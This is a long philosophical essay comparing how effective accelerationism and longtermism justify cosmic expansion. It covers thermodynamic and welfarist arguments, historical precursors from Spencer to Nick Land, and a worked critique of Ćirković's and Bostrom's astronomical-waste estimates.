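# Entropy or welfare: how effective accelerationism and longtermism justify spreading life through the universe

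## Two reasons to want life to spread through the universe

Followers of effective accelerationism (e/acc) and longtermism hope that civilisation will spread beyond Earth and eventually across galaxies. E/acc is a movement that began in 2022. Its supporters want technology and AI developed as fast as possible. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, or in its strong form the chief one, and many longtermists want AI developed with great caution. The two camps also give different reasons for wanting the expansion. Both count it as a loss when the light of a distant star with no life near it goes unused, but they disagree about what is lost.

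For longtermists, the loss is the lives that a star's energy could have supported. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms" and argued that an advanced civilisation could have used their energy to support sentient beings with lives worth living. Bostrom wrote before the word longtermism existed, but William MacAskill and Toby Ord, philosophers who helped found the effective altruism movement, have since made similar cases for a very large future. On this view, a star matters only as a means, so there would be nothing to regret if its energy could support nobody, or only miserable lives.

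For e/acc the loss is one of free energy, meaning energy that can still do work. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, and a co-founder who goes by Bayeslord urge civilisation to look for resources beyond the solar system, "as most free energy lies outwards". They call this following the "will of the universe" because, on their reading of physics, matter tends to organise itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy. Verdon still held this view in July 2026, when he told the physicist Steve Hsu in an interview that free-energy capture is a better measure of progress than pleasure, since suffering is not an objective quantity in physics. As a picture of success, Hsu described alien visitors finding that humans are capturing half the Sun's output and have started building something at the nearest star to capture all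 of its energy. Verdon agreed that this is what e/accs want.

Verdon, whom Fortune (2023) identified as a former Google quantum computing engineer, started his pseudonymous account, Beff Jezos, while he still worked for the company. He announced "effective accelerationism" in a tweet in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that he later admitted the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", and that the name is a jab at effective altruism. The *Notes* followed that summer. They grew out of long group conversations in Twitter's live audio rooms and credit an earlier post by a writer called Swarthy. Forbes revealed Verdon's identity in December 2023.

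Many people who adopted the "e/acc" label never endorsed its thermodynamic argument. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added it to their profiles in 2023, and The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) found explanations of the philosophy that ranged from the laws of thermodynamics to generative AI. The New Atlantis attributed much of the appeal to a general optimism about building things after a decade of gloom about the tech industry. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, counted at least seven sub-labels. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic, complained in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023) that the label combined several mutually exclusive positions. He estimated that perhaps 15 per cent of its users would accept human extinction, as he believed Verdon would. The share who accept the thermodynamic argument could be larger or smaller.

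### Entropy, free energy and living things

When a quarter of a litre of tea at 90 °C is left in a mug in a closed kitchen at 20 °C, the tea cools and the room warms a little. Nobody ever sees the reverse. There are vastly more ways to spread the heat evenly through the tea and room than to keep the excess in the mug, so the moving molecules almost certainly end up near the even spread. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what we observe. Boltzmann's formula for it is S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant. More generally, under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy does not decrease overall in an isolated system, which exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything outside it.

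While the tea is hotter than the room, it could drive a small engine. Free energy is the part of its energy that can still do work. For a system in surroundings at a steady temperature T, it equals U − TS, where U is the energy and S the entropy, both measured relative to their values when the tea is at room temperature. Verdon's shorthand to Hsu, "energy minus entropy", leaves out the temperature that makes the units match. The tea gives up about 73 kilojoules as it cools. A perfect engine could turn only about 7.6 of them into work, enough to lift an adult about eleven metres, and the rest would have to go into the room as heat.

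Negentropy is the gap between the entropy a system has now and the most it could have. For the tea and the kitchen together, the gap is about 26 joules per kelvin. Multiplying that by the room's temperature, 293 kelvin, gives the same 7.6 kilojoules, so negentropy and free energy here measure the same thing. Without an engine, the tea cools and all 73 kilojoules stay in the kitchen, but nobody can get any work out of them. This conversion of usable energy into waste heat is called dissipation, and it also happens to the light of the unused star.

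Someone sitting in the kitchen drinking the tea can look like an exception to the second law. A body keeps its cells in repair for decades when everything around it wears out. But a body is not an isolated system. It takes in food, which is rich in free energy, and gives off heat and waste. The second law requires only that

ΔS(body) + ΔS(surroundings) ≥ 0,

and the first term can be zero or even negative if the second is large enough. A resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts of heat, which adds about a third of a joule per kelvin to the room's entropy every second. In little more than a minute that matches the whole mug of tea. The body keeps its own order by exporting entropy to the kitchen.

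The food got its free energy from sunlight. Earth returns about as much energy to space as it receives. But it receives visible light from the hot sun and emits about twenty lower-energy infrared photons for each photon that arrives, so the outgoing radiation carries far more entropy. Nearly all life on Earth depends on this difference in entropy. The second law would hold without life, though, since starlight dissipates even if it never reaches a living thing.

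Bostrom and the e/acc founders judge this process in opposite ways. Bostrom regrets that our "endowment of negentropy" is turning into entropy without benefiting anyone. The *Notes* call it "more optimal", thermodynamically speaking, to have more entities that turn free energy into entropy faster. Their views conflict less than they seem to, because a civilisation that used the star's light would also dissipate it in the end, and Bostrom's concern is whether anyone gets to live on the energy first.

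### The Kardashev scale

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the power they use. Verdon takes this scale as e/acc's measure of progress and told Hsu that climbing it "is our destiny". Longtermists use it too, and Ord added a fourth type to Kardashev's three. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (2023), Émile Torres, a philosopher critical of both camps, quotes Ord as saying that humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, some 10,000 times less than the planet's full capacity.

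| Level | Energy source | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity, on Ord's figure | Part of one planet's supply | 1.2 × 10¹³ watts |
| Type I | A planet | 10¹⁷ watts |
| Type II | A star | 4 × 10²⁶ watts |
| Type III | A galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ watts |
| Type IV (Ord's addition) | The universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts |

The thresholds vary: Kardashev set Type I close to the energy humanity already used in the 1960s, and later writers raised it to the planet's full supply. In every version, current use is far below the higher thresholds. People now use about one part in thirty trillion of the Sun's output.

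The scale ranks civilisations only by how much power they use. A civilisation that used its star's whole output for mining would rank the same as one that used it to keep trillions of people happy. Torres calls the quarrel between the two camps a family dispute and thinks their difference matters little in practice, since maximising energy use might be the best way to maximise what longtermists value. Torres has a point, because an enormous population would need an enormous supply of energy. But a civilisation could use that much energy without supporting such a population, which would satisfy the accelerationists' reason for spreading life but not the longtermists'.

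### Whose welfare counts

The longtermist case for using the star usually starts from welfarism, the view that how good an outcome is depends only on how well the lives in it go. Total utilitarianism is the welfarist view that the best outcome has the greatest total welfare, counting everyone who ever lives. We can raise that total by making existing people happier or by adding happy people. Bostrom cautiously guesses that an average star could sustain ten billion people. If their lives would be good, leaving the star empty leaves all of their welfare out of the total.

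Not everyone accepts that it is a loss when a happy person is never born. On a person-affecting view, we owe welfare to people who exist or will exist anyway, and have no duty to create more happy people. Leaving a star unused then wrongs nobody, unless people alive today survive long enough to use it, a possibility Bostrom took seriously. Human extinction would still be terrible on this view because it would cut lives short, but the trillions who would never be born add nothing to the case against it. Much of the longtermist argument for expansion therefore depends on an old, unsettled dispute in ethics about whether there is any moral reason to bring happy people into existence.

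An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of the value the future could hold. The second kind of loss can happen even if intelligence survives and spreads. If machines surrounded the star and used all its light but felt nothing, they would be a complete success by the Kardashev measure. But Bostrom, whom Torres quotes, counts the replacement of biological intelligence by machines without consciousness as one kind of existential catastrophe.

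The e/acc founders do not welcome that outcome either. In another text that Torres quotes, Verdon and a colleague call the loss of consciousness from the universe the "absolute worst outcome". They think it unlikely because, according to the *Notes*, conscious intelligences would outcompete "zombie" ones. The *Notes* offer no evidence for this. If it were false, e/accs would have to choose between capturing the most energy and keeping the universe conscious, and a measure of energy alone could not justify choosing consciousness.

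Many longtermists are not strict welfarists. Bostrom pointed out that his conclusion still holds if human welfare is understood more broadly to include noble character, meaningful relationships and the appreciation of beauty. It can also hold if diversity is valuable in itself, provided that a significant part of what matters keeps adding up as the population grows. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) also appeals to what the living owe to past generations, which doesn't depend on future welfare. These additions make the position harder to refute by attacking utilitarianism, but also less exact, because there is no common unit for happiness, diversity and obligations to past generations.

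### Likely, aimed at, or good

E/acc writers often make their case by saying that the universe favours expansion. This can mean that expansion is likely, that it is a goal of nature, or that it is good, and each claim needs a different kind of support. The *Notes* contain all three. They say that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy, adding in brackets that this is meant "in terms of probability". A few lines later, they refer to the universe's will. They also make it a goal of e/acc to help the process along.

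A hot cup of tea will very likely cool, but that doesn't mean the kitchen has a goal of cooling it or that reheating it is wrong. Claims about likelihood can be tested by calculation and observation. To show that nature has a goal, one would need to explain what it means for something without a mind to aim at anything, and the second law doesn't provide that explanation. The claim that expansion is good is a moral one, and it could be true even if expansion were unlikely and nature had no goals. Thermodynamic teleology combines these three claims, holding that the laws of heat and energy give the universe a direction that people ought to further.

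Facts alone do not entail what anyone should do, a point that goes back to David Hume in 1739 and that philosophers call the is-ought gap. "Matter tends to capture free energy" implies nothing about our duties until someone adds a premise such as "people ought to further whatever matter tends to do". A reader commenting beneath the *Notes* tests that premise by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil. The doctor may be right about what happens to the nutrients, but those facts alone do not justify withholding treatment.

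Bostrom's argument also needs a premise about value to get from what is the case to what ought to be. The claim that a star could support ten billion happy people is about physics and biology, and it gives no one a reason to go there without the further premise that more happy lives make the world better. He states that premise openly, as the view of a utilitarian, so a reader who rejects it knows where they disagree with him. An e/acc supporter could likewise defend free-energy capture as a basic value. Torres's charge that Verdon simply treats what is the case as what ought to be would then fail, and the question would be whether that value is plausible.

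Some e/accs reply differently to the is-ought objection. A critic who had listened to Verdon and others in live discussions reported, in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, that they say it is pointless to fight the universe, since you will lose. This is a hostile, second-hand account, but Verdon told Hsu something close to it in 2026, when he said that people have no power to stop progress and that those who refuse to climb the Kardashev scale will be left behind by those who do. This reply is again a claim about what is likely. It gives a reason to pursue growth to anyone who mainly wants to last, because growth may be the means, but not to someone who would be content with a smaller civilisation that treated its members well. It is also hard to reconcile with Verdon's advice in the same interview. He advised a hypothetical young man with technical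 training to find the work that would do most to move civilisation up the scale, which is sensible only if the climb depends on what people choose to do.

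## Earlier attempts to draw values from energy and evolution, 1850s–1990s

The argument that people ought to help nature along in its current direction was popular in Victorian Britain. Its supporters appealed to evolution, whereas e/acc appeals to thermodynamics. The best known was the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who had argued since the 1850s that everything from embryos to societies develops from the simple to the complex. He coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864. By 1903 the biologist T. H. Huxley and the philosopher G. E. Moore had published the main objections that e/acc's argument now faces.

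### Spencer and his critics

In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer treated morality as the latest stage in the evolution of behaviour. He argued that as people come to live closer together, the most evolved conduct becomes "less and less militant and more and more industrial", so that they stop injuring one another and start to cooperate. He concluded that conduct "gains ethical sanction" to the extent that it is peaceful and cooperative.

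In his Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893), Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, agreed that moral feelings had probably evolved, but said that immoral feelings had too. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist," he said, so knowing how we came to admire kindness gives us no better reason to prefer it to cruelty than we had before. He also blamed some of the confusion on the word "fittest", which suggests "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he pointed out, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic algae.

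Huxley went further and said that a society makes moral progress by combating the "cosmic process" of struggle. This is harder to defend, because if nature has no moral authority, its tendencies give us no more reason to resist them than to obey them. He wanted to resist the struggle because it favours self-assertion, while morality requires people to restrain themselves and help others. Yet he noted in the same lecture that wolves can hunt in packs only because they refrain from attacking each other. Competition therefore sometimes favours restraint too, much as Spencer had thought.

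Whether we should help or resist a natural tendency must then depend on how it affects those who live under it. Huxley thought that pain grows in quantity and intensity as animals become more highly organised, and that it is greatest in civilised humans. If he was right, spreading complex life would also spread suffering.

Moore made the logical objection precise in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He accused Spencer of proving that some conduct is more evolved and then claiming to have proved it better, apparently without noticing the missing step. This objection applies Hume's is-ought gap to evolution. Moore's own contribution was to rule out closing the gap by defining "better" as "more evolved". If the two expressions meant the same, "more evolved conduct is better" would mean only "more evolved conduct is more evolved", which nobody would bother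 to argue for. We can know that some conduct is highly evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Moore held that good is "simple, unanalysable, indefinable", and he called the mistake of identifying it with a natural property the naturalistic fallacy.

Moore's objection applies to welfare as much as to evolution. He suspected Spencer of sometimes taking "good" to mean "pleasant", and a longtermist who defined "good" as "containing more welfare" would make the same mistake. Bostrom avoids this mistake by stating his utilitarian premise openly.

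Moore established less than his reputation suggests. He granted that the more evolved might be better, and that someone could believe this without fallacy if they had judged on independent grounds that evolution has been progress. He also allowed that evolution might be a reliable sign of what is good, but we would have to settle what is good before we could know that, and by then we would hardly need the sign. He thought evolution was plainly helpful only for finding out what people can achieve and by what means.

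Two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as chemists showed when they discovered that water is H₂O. An e/acc supporter could similarly claim to have discovered that goodness is free-energy capture, but it is hard to see what observation would confirm this.

Moore also objected that Spencer treated evolution as a universal law. He argued that the rise from lower to higher forms only happened on Earth because conditions were favourable, and that under other conditions Darwin's laws would produce decline or the extinction of humanity. E/acc's founders have a stronger scientific basis, since the second law of thermodynamics really is a law. They also draw on the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how matter can organise itself when driven by outside energy. But the growth of a civilisation, like Spencer's evolution, needs particular conditions as well as general laws,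 and nothing guarantees that those conditions will last.

Spencer also had two standards of value and, as Moore showed, never chose between them. He praised what was more evolved, but he also wrote that life is good or bad according to whether it brings "a surplus of agreeable feeling". He thought the two standards agreed, because more evolved conduct produces more life, and more life is better as long as it is pleasant on the whole. Moore answered that a small amount of intensely pleasant life could contain more pleasure than a vast amount that was only just worth living. For example, a thousand people who each enjoy 100 units of pleasure have 100,000 units in total, while ten thousand people who each enjoy one unit have only 10,000. Someone who still prefers the larger population values the quantity of life for its own sake. A total utilitarian would choose the smaller population here,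 while someone who ranked civilisations by power would first ask which used more energy.

### Ostwald's energetic imperative

The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who won a Nobel Prize in 1909, held that every process, including thought and social life, is a transformation of energy. From this he drew a rule that he later called the energetic imperative: don't waste energy, use it. He considered it superior to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that we should act only on principles that could serve as a law for everyone, and he thought Kant's rule was a special case of his own. He reasoned that unfair treatment provokes opposition, which disperses energy, so fairness saves energy.

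Ostwald started from the second law and concluded that the task of culture is to limit dissipation so that people can use the energy first. The sociologist Max Weber (1909), in *"Energetic" Theories of Culture*, a review of the book in which Ostwald set out this theory, explained how he measured success:

efficiency = usable energy obtained ÷ raw energy consumed.

The ratio is always below one. An oil lamp turned about 2 per cent of its fuel's energy into light, and a gas lamp with an incandescent mantle about 10 per cent. To get ten watts of light, a household would need 500 watts of fuel with the oil lamp and 100 with the gas lamp. The gas lamp is therefore five times better by Ostwald's measure, but the household with the oil lamp is five times more advanced by Kardashev's.

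Ostwald wanted people to find new sources of energy, but he thought a lasting economy had to live on the sunlight that arrives each year, and he regarded the rapid burning of coal as squandering an inheritance. He accepted that people must convert energy at some speed to benefit from it, but he thought that past a certain point, going faster destroyed more free energy than it was worth. The founders of e/acc recommend nearly the reverse, since they favour faster dissipation.

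Weber called Ostwald's book "pitifully bad" but reviewed it at length because he thought its mistakes were typical. He called the general error naturalism, which he defined as the attempt to derive value judgements from scientific facts. One of his objections resembles Moore's. If "culturally advanced" just means "energetically advanced", it is a tautology that culture advances as people use energy better. If it means something else, the claim needs evidence, and Weber had evidence against it. Human muscle converted its fuel more efficiently than the best generator of the day, so efficiency alone could not explain why power looms had replaced hand looms. A beautifully made table takes a great deal of energy to produce but contains no more calories than a lump of wood of the same size, so Ostwald's ratio does not measure what makes the table worth having.

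Weber also asked where the obligation came from. Ostwald had written that living things face the problem of securing the longest possible life, with the species counted as a single entity. Weber replied, "So what do I care about 'the species'?" Many people care about it a great deal, but no efficiency ratio shows that they should. Anyone who asks us to help civilisation climb the Kardashev scale faces the same question. Longtermists can answer that the species matters for the sake of the people in it.

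Weber also criticised the historian L. M. Hartmann, who expected history to move towards collectivisation and concluded that people had a duty to advance it. Weber observed that every important theory of how socialism would develop placed the achievements of Rockefeller and Morgan among its early stages, so Hartmann's rule would make the great monopolists ethically admirable.

The Belgian industrialist Ernest Solvay, to whom Ostwald dedicated the book, had written a formula for a society's energy yield. It multiplied each person's usable energy by a coefficient for its social usefulness. Weber objected that the coefficient was a value judgement disguised as mathematics, not that it was hard to measure, and remarked that he and Solvay must have "totally different coefficients". His objection also applies to Verdon's choice of free energy as a yardstick, because we can measure a quantity precisely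 without knowing how much it matters.

Ostwald used the imperative to support conflicting political positions. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ostwald, Wilhelm (1853–1932)*, he condemned war as a waste of energy before 1914, then justified his militant nationalism during the First World War by claiming that the German state wasted the least energy and was the most highly evolved form of society. Pacifists and nationalists can both appeal to a rule against waste because each group has its own idea of what the energy is for.

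Weber conceded that sociologists could learn from energy-based accounts of technical and economic change. But few of them tried to learn from Ostwald. In *Sociology, Culture and Energy*, Stewart attributes this mainly to Weber's review.

### Lotka's principle and its later uses

Alfred Lotka, an American biophysicist who had studied in Leipzig while Ostwald taught there, asked which organisms win the struggle for existence, a question that can be answered without deciding what is good. His *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922) started from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's observation that living things compete above all for available energy. Species that are good at capturing energy and using it to preserve themselves will displace those that are not. If organisms already use all the energy within reach, this only diverts energy from one species to another, but a species that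 taps unused energy increases the total flow through living things.

Lotka made the argument in words, but it amounts to

P = e × M × r,

where P is the energy flowing through living things each year and M is their total mass. The rate r is the number of times a year that this matter passes through the cycle of growth and consumption, and e is the energy that each kilogram carries on each pass. Organisms can raise M by spreading over bare ground, or r by growing faster. Lotka's example was American farming, which then produced about 1.37 × 10¹⁴ kilocalories of food a year, enough for some 105 million people. If farmers could double the speed at which crops grew and harvest twice a year, the average mass standing in the fields would stay the same, r would double and the land could feed twice as many people. Natural selection, he concluded, tends to maximise the energy flow "so far as compatible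 with the constraints to which the system is subject".

Lotka called it only probable that evolution as a whole maximises the flow of energy, because selection can work only on the variants that happen to arise. If the supply of energy is fixed, the advantage goes to the organism that uses it most economically, which is closer to Ostwald's ideal than to e/acc's. Lotka also admitted that he had yet to establish what "compatible with the constraints" meant. This gap is serious because a defender of the principle could blame any shortfall from the maximum on some constraint.

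Biologists have disagreed about what, if anything, life maximises. Just before Lotka published, James Johnstone had argued that living processes slow the growth of entropy, since plants store sunlight and selection weeds out wasteful activity in animals. Lotka was not wholly convinced, because the first animals in a world of plants must have sped up dissipation. Half a century later, in *Energy and Evolution*, Van Valen proposed that selection maximises only "expansive energy", the energy that organisms use for growth and reproduction. In a recent commentary, *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, Bettencourt writes that Lotka's idea must be true "because it follows from the laws of physics". Lotka did not claim that much, and physics does not guarantee that the right variants will appear or that untapped energy will remain for them to use.

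Even if the principle is true, no recommendation follows from it. Lotka thought it probable that humans, by speeding up the circulation of matter through living things, had been "unconsciously fulfilling a law of nature", but he did not say that they had a duty to continue. The quantity he described also differs from the total entropy that the universe produces, most of which involves no living thing.

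The ecologist Howard Odum extended the idea much further. In 1955, he and Richard Pinkerton formalised it for all open systems, and in 1971 he named it the maximum power principle (Majaca, 2026, *How Much Fascism in the Maximum Power Principle?*). He applied it to coral reefs and industrial economies, and later called it a fourth law of thermodynamics.

Majaca's essay, published in September 2026, criticizes the Gaza reconstruction plan, Europe's policy on critical minerals and Sam Altman of OpenAI, among other targets. That February, Altman had defended AI's electricity use by pointing to the energy it takes to produce a human being. Majaca traces a line from Ostwald through Lotka to Odum and argues that, along it, "counting", which reduces people, animals and minerals to amounts of energy, has gone together with "clearing", which removes people from places whose resources someone else wants.

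Her most telling case is Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific, where Howard Odum and his brother Eugene measured a coral reef's energy budget in 1954 for the US Atomic Energy Commission. The US Navy had removed the inhabitants seven years earlier to make room for nuclear tests. Because nobody was fishing there any more, the Odums could treat the reef as a system with a clear boundary.

This history shows that scientists could draw up an energy account that left out the people with the best claim to the place. It gives less support to Majaca's charge that Lotka carried Ostwald's moral programme into evolutionary biology. Lotka's paper contains no moral programme, and he stated that his principle rested on "entirely different grounds" from a similar-looking principle of Ostwald's.

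She is more persuasive about the word "unused". She compares Lotka's "unutilized residue" of matter and energy with John Locke's description of uncultivated American land as waste, which helped to justify taking it from the people who lived there. Longtermists and e/accs describe distant stars in similar terms. The comparison with colonial land is incomplete, because astronomers know of nobody living around those stars. But a resource is unused only relative to some purpose, so anyone who calls starlight wasted has already assumed a purpose for it.

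### Nick Land's process without a purpose

Spencer and Ostwald both expected the processes they described to benefit people. Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, gave up that expectation. Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), looked back on this line of thought and explained it in terms of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback: when a room gets too warm, it turns the heating down, and the temperature returns to where it was. With positive feedback, each change produces more change in the same direction. In the simplest mathematical form, the two cases are

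dx/dt = −k(x − x₀) and dx/dt = kx,

with k positive. In the thermostat's equation x settles at the target x₀, while in the other it grows exponentially for as long as k stays the same. Land sees capitalism as positive feedback, in which commerce stimulates industry and industry stimulates commerce. Such a process needs no goal beyond itself. "It grows in order to grow," he wrote, and "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master."

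Earlier writers had wanted to speed capitalism up for the sake of something else. Land quotes Karl Marx, who said in 1848 that he favoured free trade because it would hasten the social revolution. He also quotes the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who suggested in 1972 that the revolutionary path might be to "accelerate the process" of the market. Land himself sees no goal beyond acceleration. When Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed an anti-capitalist accelerationism in 2013, he dismissed it because, he argued, anything able to keep driving acceleration is by nature capital. That makes his thesis true by definition, which is the fault Weber found in Ostwald. Land also does not measure the feedback or explain what might limit it, whereas Lotka at least acknowledged that constraints exist.

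E/acc's *Notes* credit Land for the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Like him, they describe a system that organises itself without anyone in charge, but they add an argument from thermodynamics where he had relied on feedback. They also drop his indifference to how humans fare. Land calls the process "inherently nihilistic", whereas the founders of e/acc want conscious life to flourish and spread.

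The change leaves e/acc with more to defend. Land does not say that the growth of capital is good, so Moore's and Weber's objections barely apply to him, but he also gives no one a reason to promote it. E/acc wants people to devote their careers to growth, so it has to give them a reason, and its founders look for one in physics. They also need a reason to expect growth to keep benefiting people, which Land's account does not provide. If humans are only capital's temporary host, it could keep growing after machines had taken over all the work people now do to sustain it.

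## How Ćirković and Bostrom counted the cost of delay, 2002–2003

Longtermists want civilisation to grow for the sake of the people who would then live, so to judge how much is lost by delay, they have to estimate how many such people there would be. Milan Ćirković (2002), an astronomer in Belgrade, was one of the first to try, in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* quotes his estimate, criticises it and offers another. Walker (2002), in *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, announced the two papers in June 2002 as the opening pair of an online symposium, a year before the philosophy journal *Utilitas* published Bostrom's paper.

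### Starlight that nobody uses

In the late 1990s astronomers discovered from distant supernovae that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Ćirković thought this should change a civilisation's plans, and he explained why with a story about scientists in an imaginary universe. At first they expect to reach more and more galaxies, and they expect life to last forever by cooling down and living ever more slowly, as the physicist Freeman Dyson had proposed in 1979. Then they learn that the expansion is accelerating, so galaxies beyond a certain distance are permanently out of reach. Space also has a minimum temperature, around 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in our universe, so life cannot go on slowing down indefinitely. The scientists' descendants can still have a very long future, but only if they start early.

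To measure what they would lose by waiting, Ćirković counted "observer-moments", which are short stretches of someone's conscious life. A civilisation's total is

Θ = ∫ N(t) σ(t) dt,

where N(t) is the number of observers at time t and σ(t) is the average rate at which each of them has such moments. Ćirković (2004), in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, an expanded version of the paper, conjectured that intelligent communities tend to maximise this total, because they need observers to achieve anything else. He admitted that the conjecture was highly uncertain. It is also a claim about what civilisations do, not about what they should do, and a miserable moment adds as much to Θ as a happy one.

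Ćirković based his estimate on the Local Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes ours, and put its light output at 10¹² suns. He assumed that our descendants will eventually use all of that light to process information, that no other civilisation is there already, and that settlement will follow the same course whenever it begins. On these assumptions, if they set out a century late, they reach every star a century late, and the light it radiates in that century turns into entropy without anyone using it. Ćirković therefore started from the rate at which stars produce entropy and counted it as a loss, whereas the founders of e/acc, twenty years later, treated the production of entropy as a sign of progress.

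Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, kT ln 2, which is smaller in colder surroundings. At 2.73 kelvin, the present temperature of the radiation that fills space, it is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. The supercluster gives off some 1.2 × 10⁴⁸ joules in a century, enough for about 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits. Ćirković's formula for the information lost is

ΔI = 5 × 10⁷⁰ × q × (L / 10¹² suns) × (Δt / 100 years) × (2.73 K / T) bits,

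where L is the light output, Δt the delay and q the fraction of the energy that the civilisation manages to use for computing. He set q at 0.1, divided by 10²³ bits, which was Dyson's figure for the complexity of a human being, and got 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes lost per century of delay. He marked the equation with three exclamation marks.

The last step contains a mistake. Dyson's 10²³ bits is roughly the entropy a person produces in one moment of consciousness, which he took to last about a second. Dividing by it gives seconds of human life rather than lifetimes. A hundred-year life contains about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the estimate should have been around 2 × 10³⁷ lifetimes.

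### Bostrom's count

Bostrom quoted the figure as 10⁴⁶ and objected to something else. Ćirković had offered it as a lower bound, yet no known technology could come close to putting all that lost entropy to use. (With q at 0.1 Ćirković had assumed a tenth of it, which is still far beyond any known machine.) Bostrom preferred to count stars, and to rely only on computers that engineers had already outlined in some detail:

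10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per brain = 10³⁸ people at a time.

The middle figure comes from a proposal to run planet-sized computers, built by molecular nanotechnology, on a star's energy. The people would be simulations, and Bostrom thought that simulating convincing surroundings for them would take little extra computing power. If each person lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. That is 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which he rounded up to 10²⁹.

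Some readers will doubt that a simulated person can be conscious, so Bostrom made a second estimate with biological humans. With 10¹⁰ people around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would still mean more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) fewer lives.

| | Ćirković, with the unit corrected | Bostrom, simulated people | Bostrom, biological people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, or suns' worth of light | 10¹² | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
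| Computing per star, each second | 10⁴⁸ bits | 10⁴² operations | none needed |
| Computing per person, each second | 10²³ bits | 10¹⁷ operations | none needed |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁷ | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |

With the unit corrected, the two men's estimates agree to within a factor of ten, mostly by luck. Ćirković assumes that computers can get about a million times as much computing out of a star as Bostrom does, but he also allows each person about a million times as much, so the two differences nearly cancel. Whether simulated people count changes the estimate far more, by a factor of 10¹⁵. Bostrom said the exact numbers didn't matter, only that they were huge.

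The loss of potential lives is a loss of value only if those lives would be good. Bostrom stated this assumption and called it weak, because people commonly suppose that even present lives are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally favourable conditions. But it might not provide them, and if the lives were bad enough, delay would be a benefit. Bostrom also had to assume that nobody else would settle the stars first. He considered only one supercluster partly because this assumption is less certain over a larger region.

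### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

If one second's delay prevents 10²⁹ lives, a utilitarian should seemingly do everything possible to hurry. Ćirković drew roughly that conclusion, warning that excessive caution about settling space might already have deprived humanity of a substantial fraction of its possible observer-moments. Bostrom rejected it because a delay eliminates only part of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe could destroy all of it.

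Suppose that the stars can support v worthwhile lives a year for T years, and that humanity has a chance P of surviving to settle them. If settlement starts d years late, the expected number of lives is P × v × (T − d). Now suppose that the delay raises the chance of success by one percentage point. The longest delay worth accepting is the one that leaves the expected total unchanged:

(P + 0.01) × v × (T − d) = P × v × T, so d = 0.01 T / (P + 0.01).

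Galaxies last for billions of years, so let T be one billion. Since P + 0.01 cannot exceed 1, d is at least 10 million years, which is Bostrom's figure. If the chance of success starts at 50 per cent, d is nearly 20 million years. At 10³⁸ lives per century, a billion years would contain 10⁴⁵ lives, and one per cent of that is 10⁴³. A ten-year delay would lose 10³⁷ lives, a million times fewer. Bostrom concluded that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

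The number of lives per year, v, cancels out, so the choice between speed and safety depends on how short a year is compared with the whole future. Someone who accepts only the estimate for biological lives should therefore trade speed against safety at the same rate as someone who accepts the one for simulated lives. The size of these estimates matters when we compare either aim with something else, such as relieving poverty.

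The researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar result in 2013 without counting potential lives, in an argument summarised in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on Bostrom's idea. He reasoned that because the universe has existed for about 10 billion years, we shouldn't expect it to lose much more than one part in 10 billion of its potential each year. At that rate, a decade's delay would lose about a billionth of the total, while a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe reduces the expected total by a thousandth. A century's delay would lose one part in 100 million, far less than the substantial fraction that worried Ćirković.

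Bostrom's exchange rate rests on the assumption that waiting loses only time. Ćirković thought that it would also reduce safety. He had left existential risk out of his figure, and he believed this made the figure too low, because a civilisation that has not spread is more exposed to every kind of catastrophe. If the danger were 20 per cent a century and ended once people had settled other stars, about five years of extra waiting would cancel the whole one-percentage-point reduction in risk.

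The two men's disagreement about speed is partly about facts. Expansion could make humanity safer by spreading people out, but the technology it requires could destroy them first. According to the Forum's entry, this danger is decisive because most existential risk comes from new technologies. Bostrom's formula cannot establish whether that is right, but if it is, the effect of faster progress on risk matters far more than the starlight it would save.

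### Which assumptions he could relax

Bostrom's argument for regretting the unused stars also allows for some discounting of future goods and for values that cannot simply be summed. But he made these concessions before he compared speed with safety, and that comparison does not hold under all of them.

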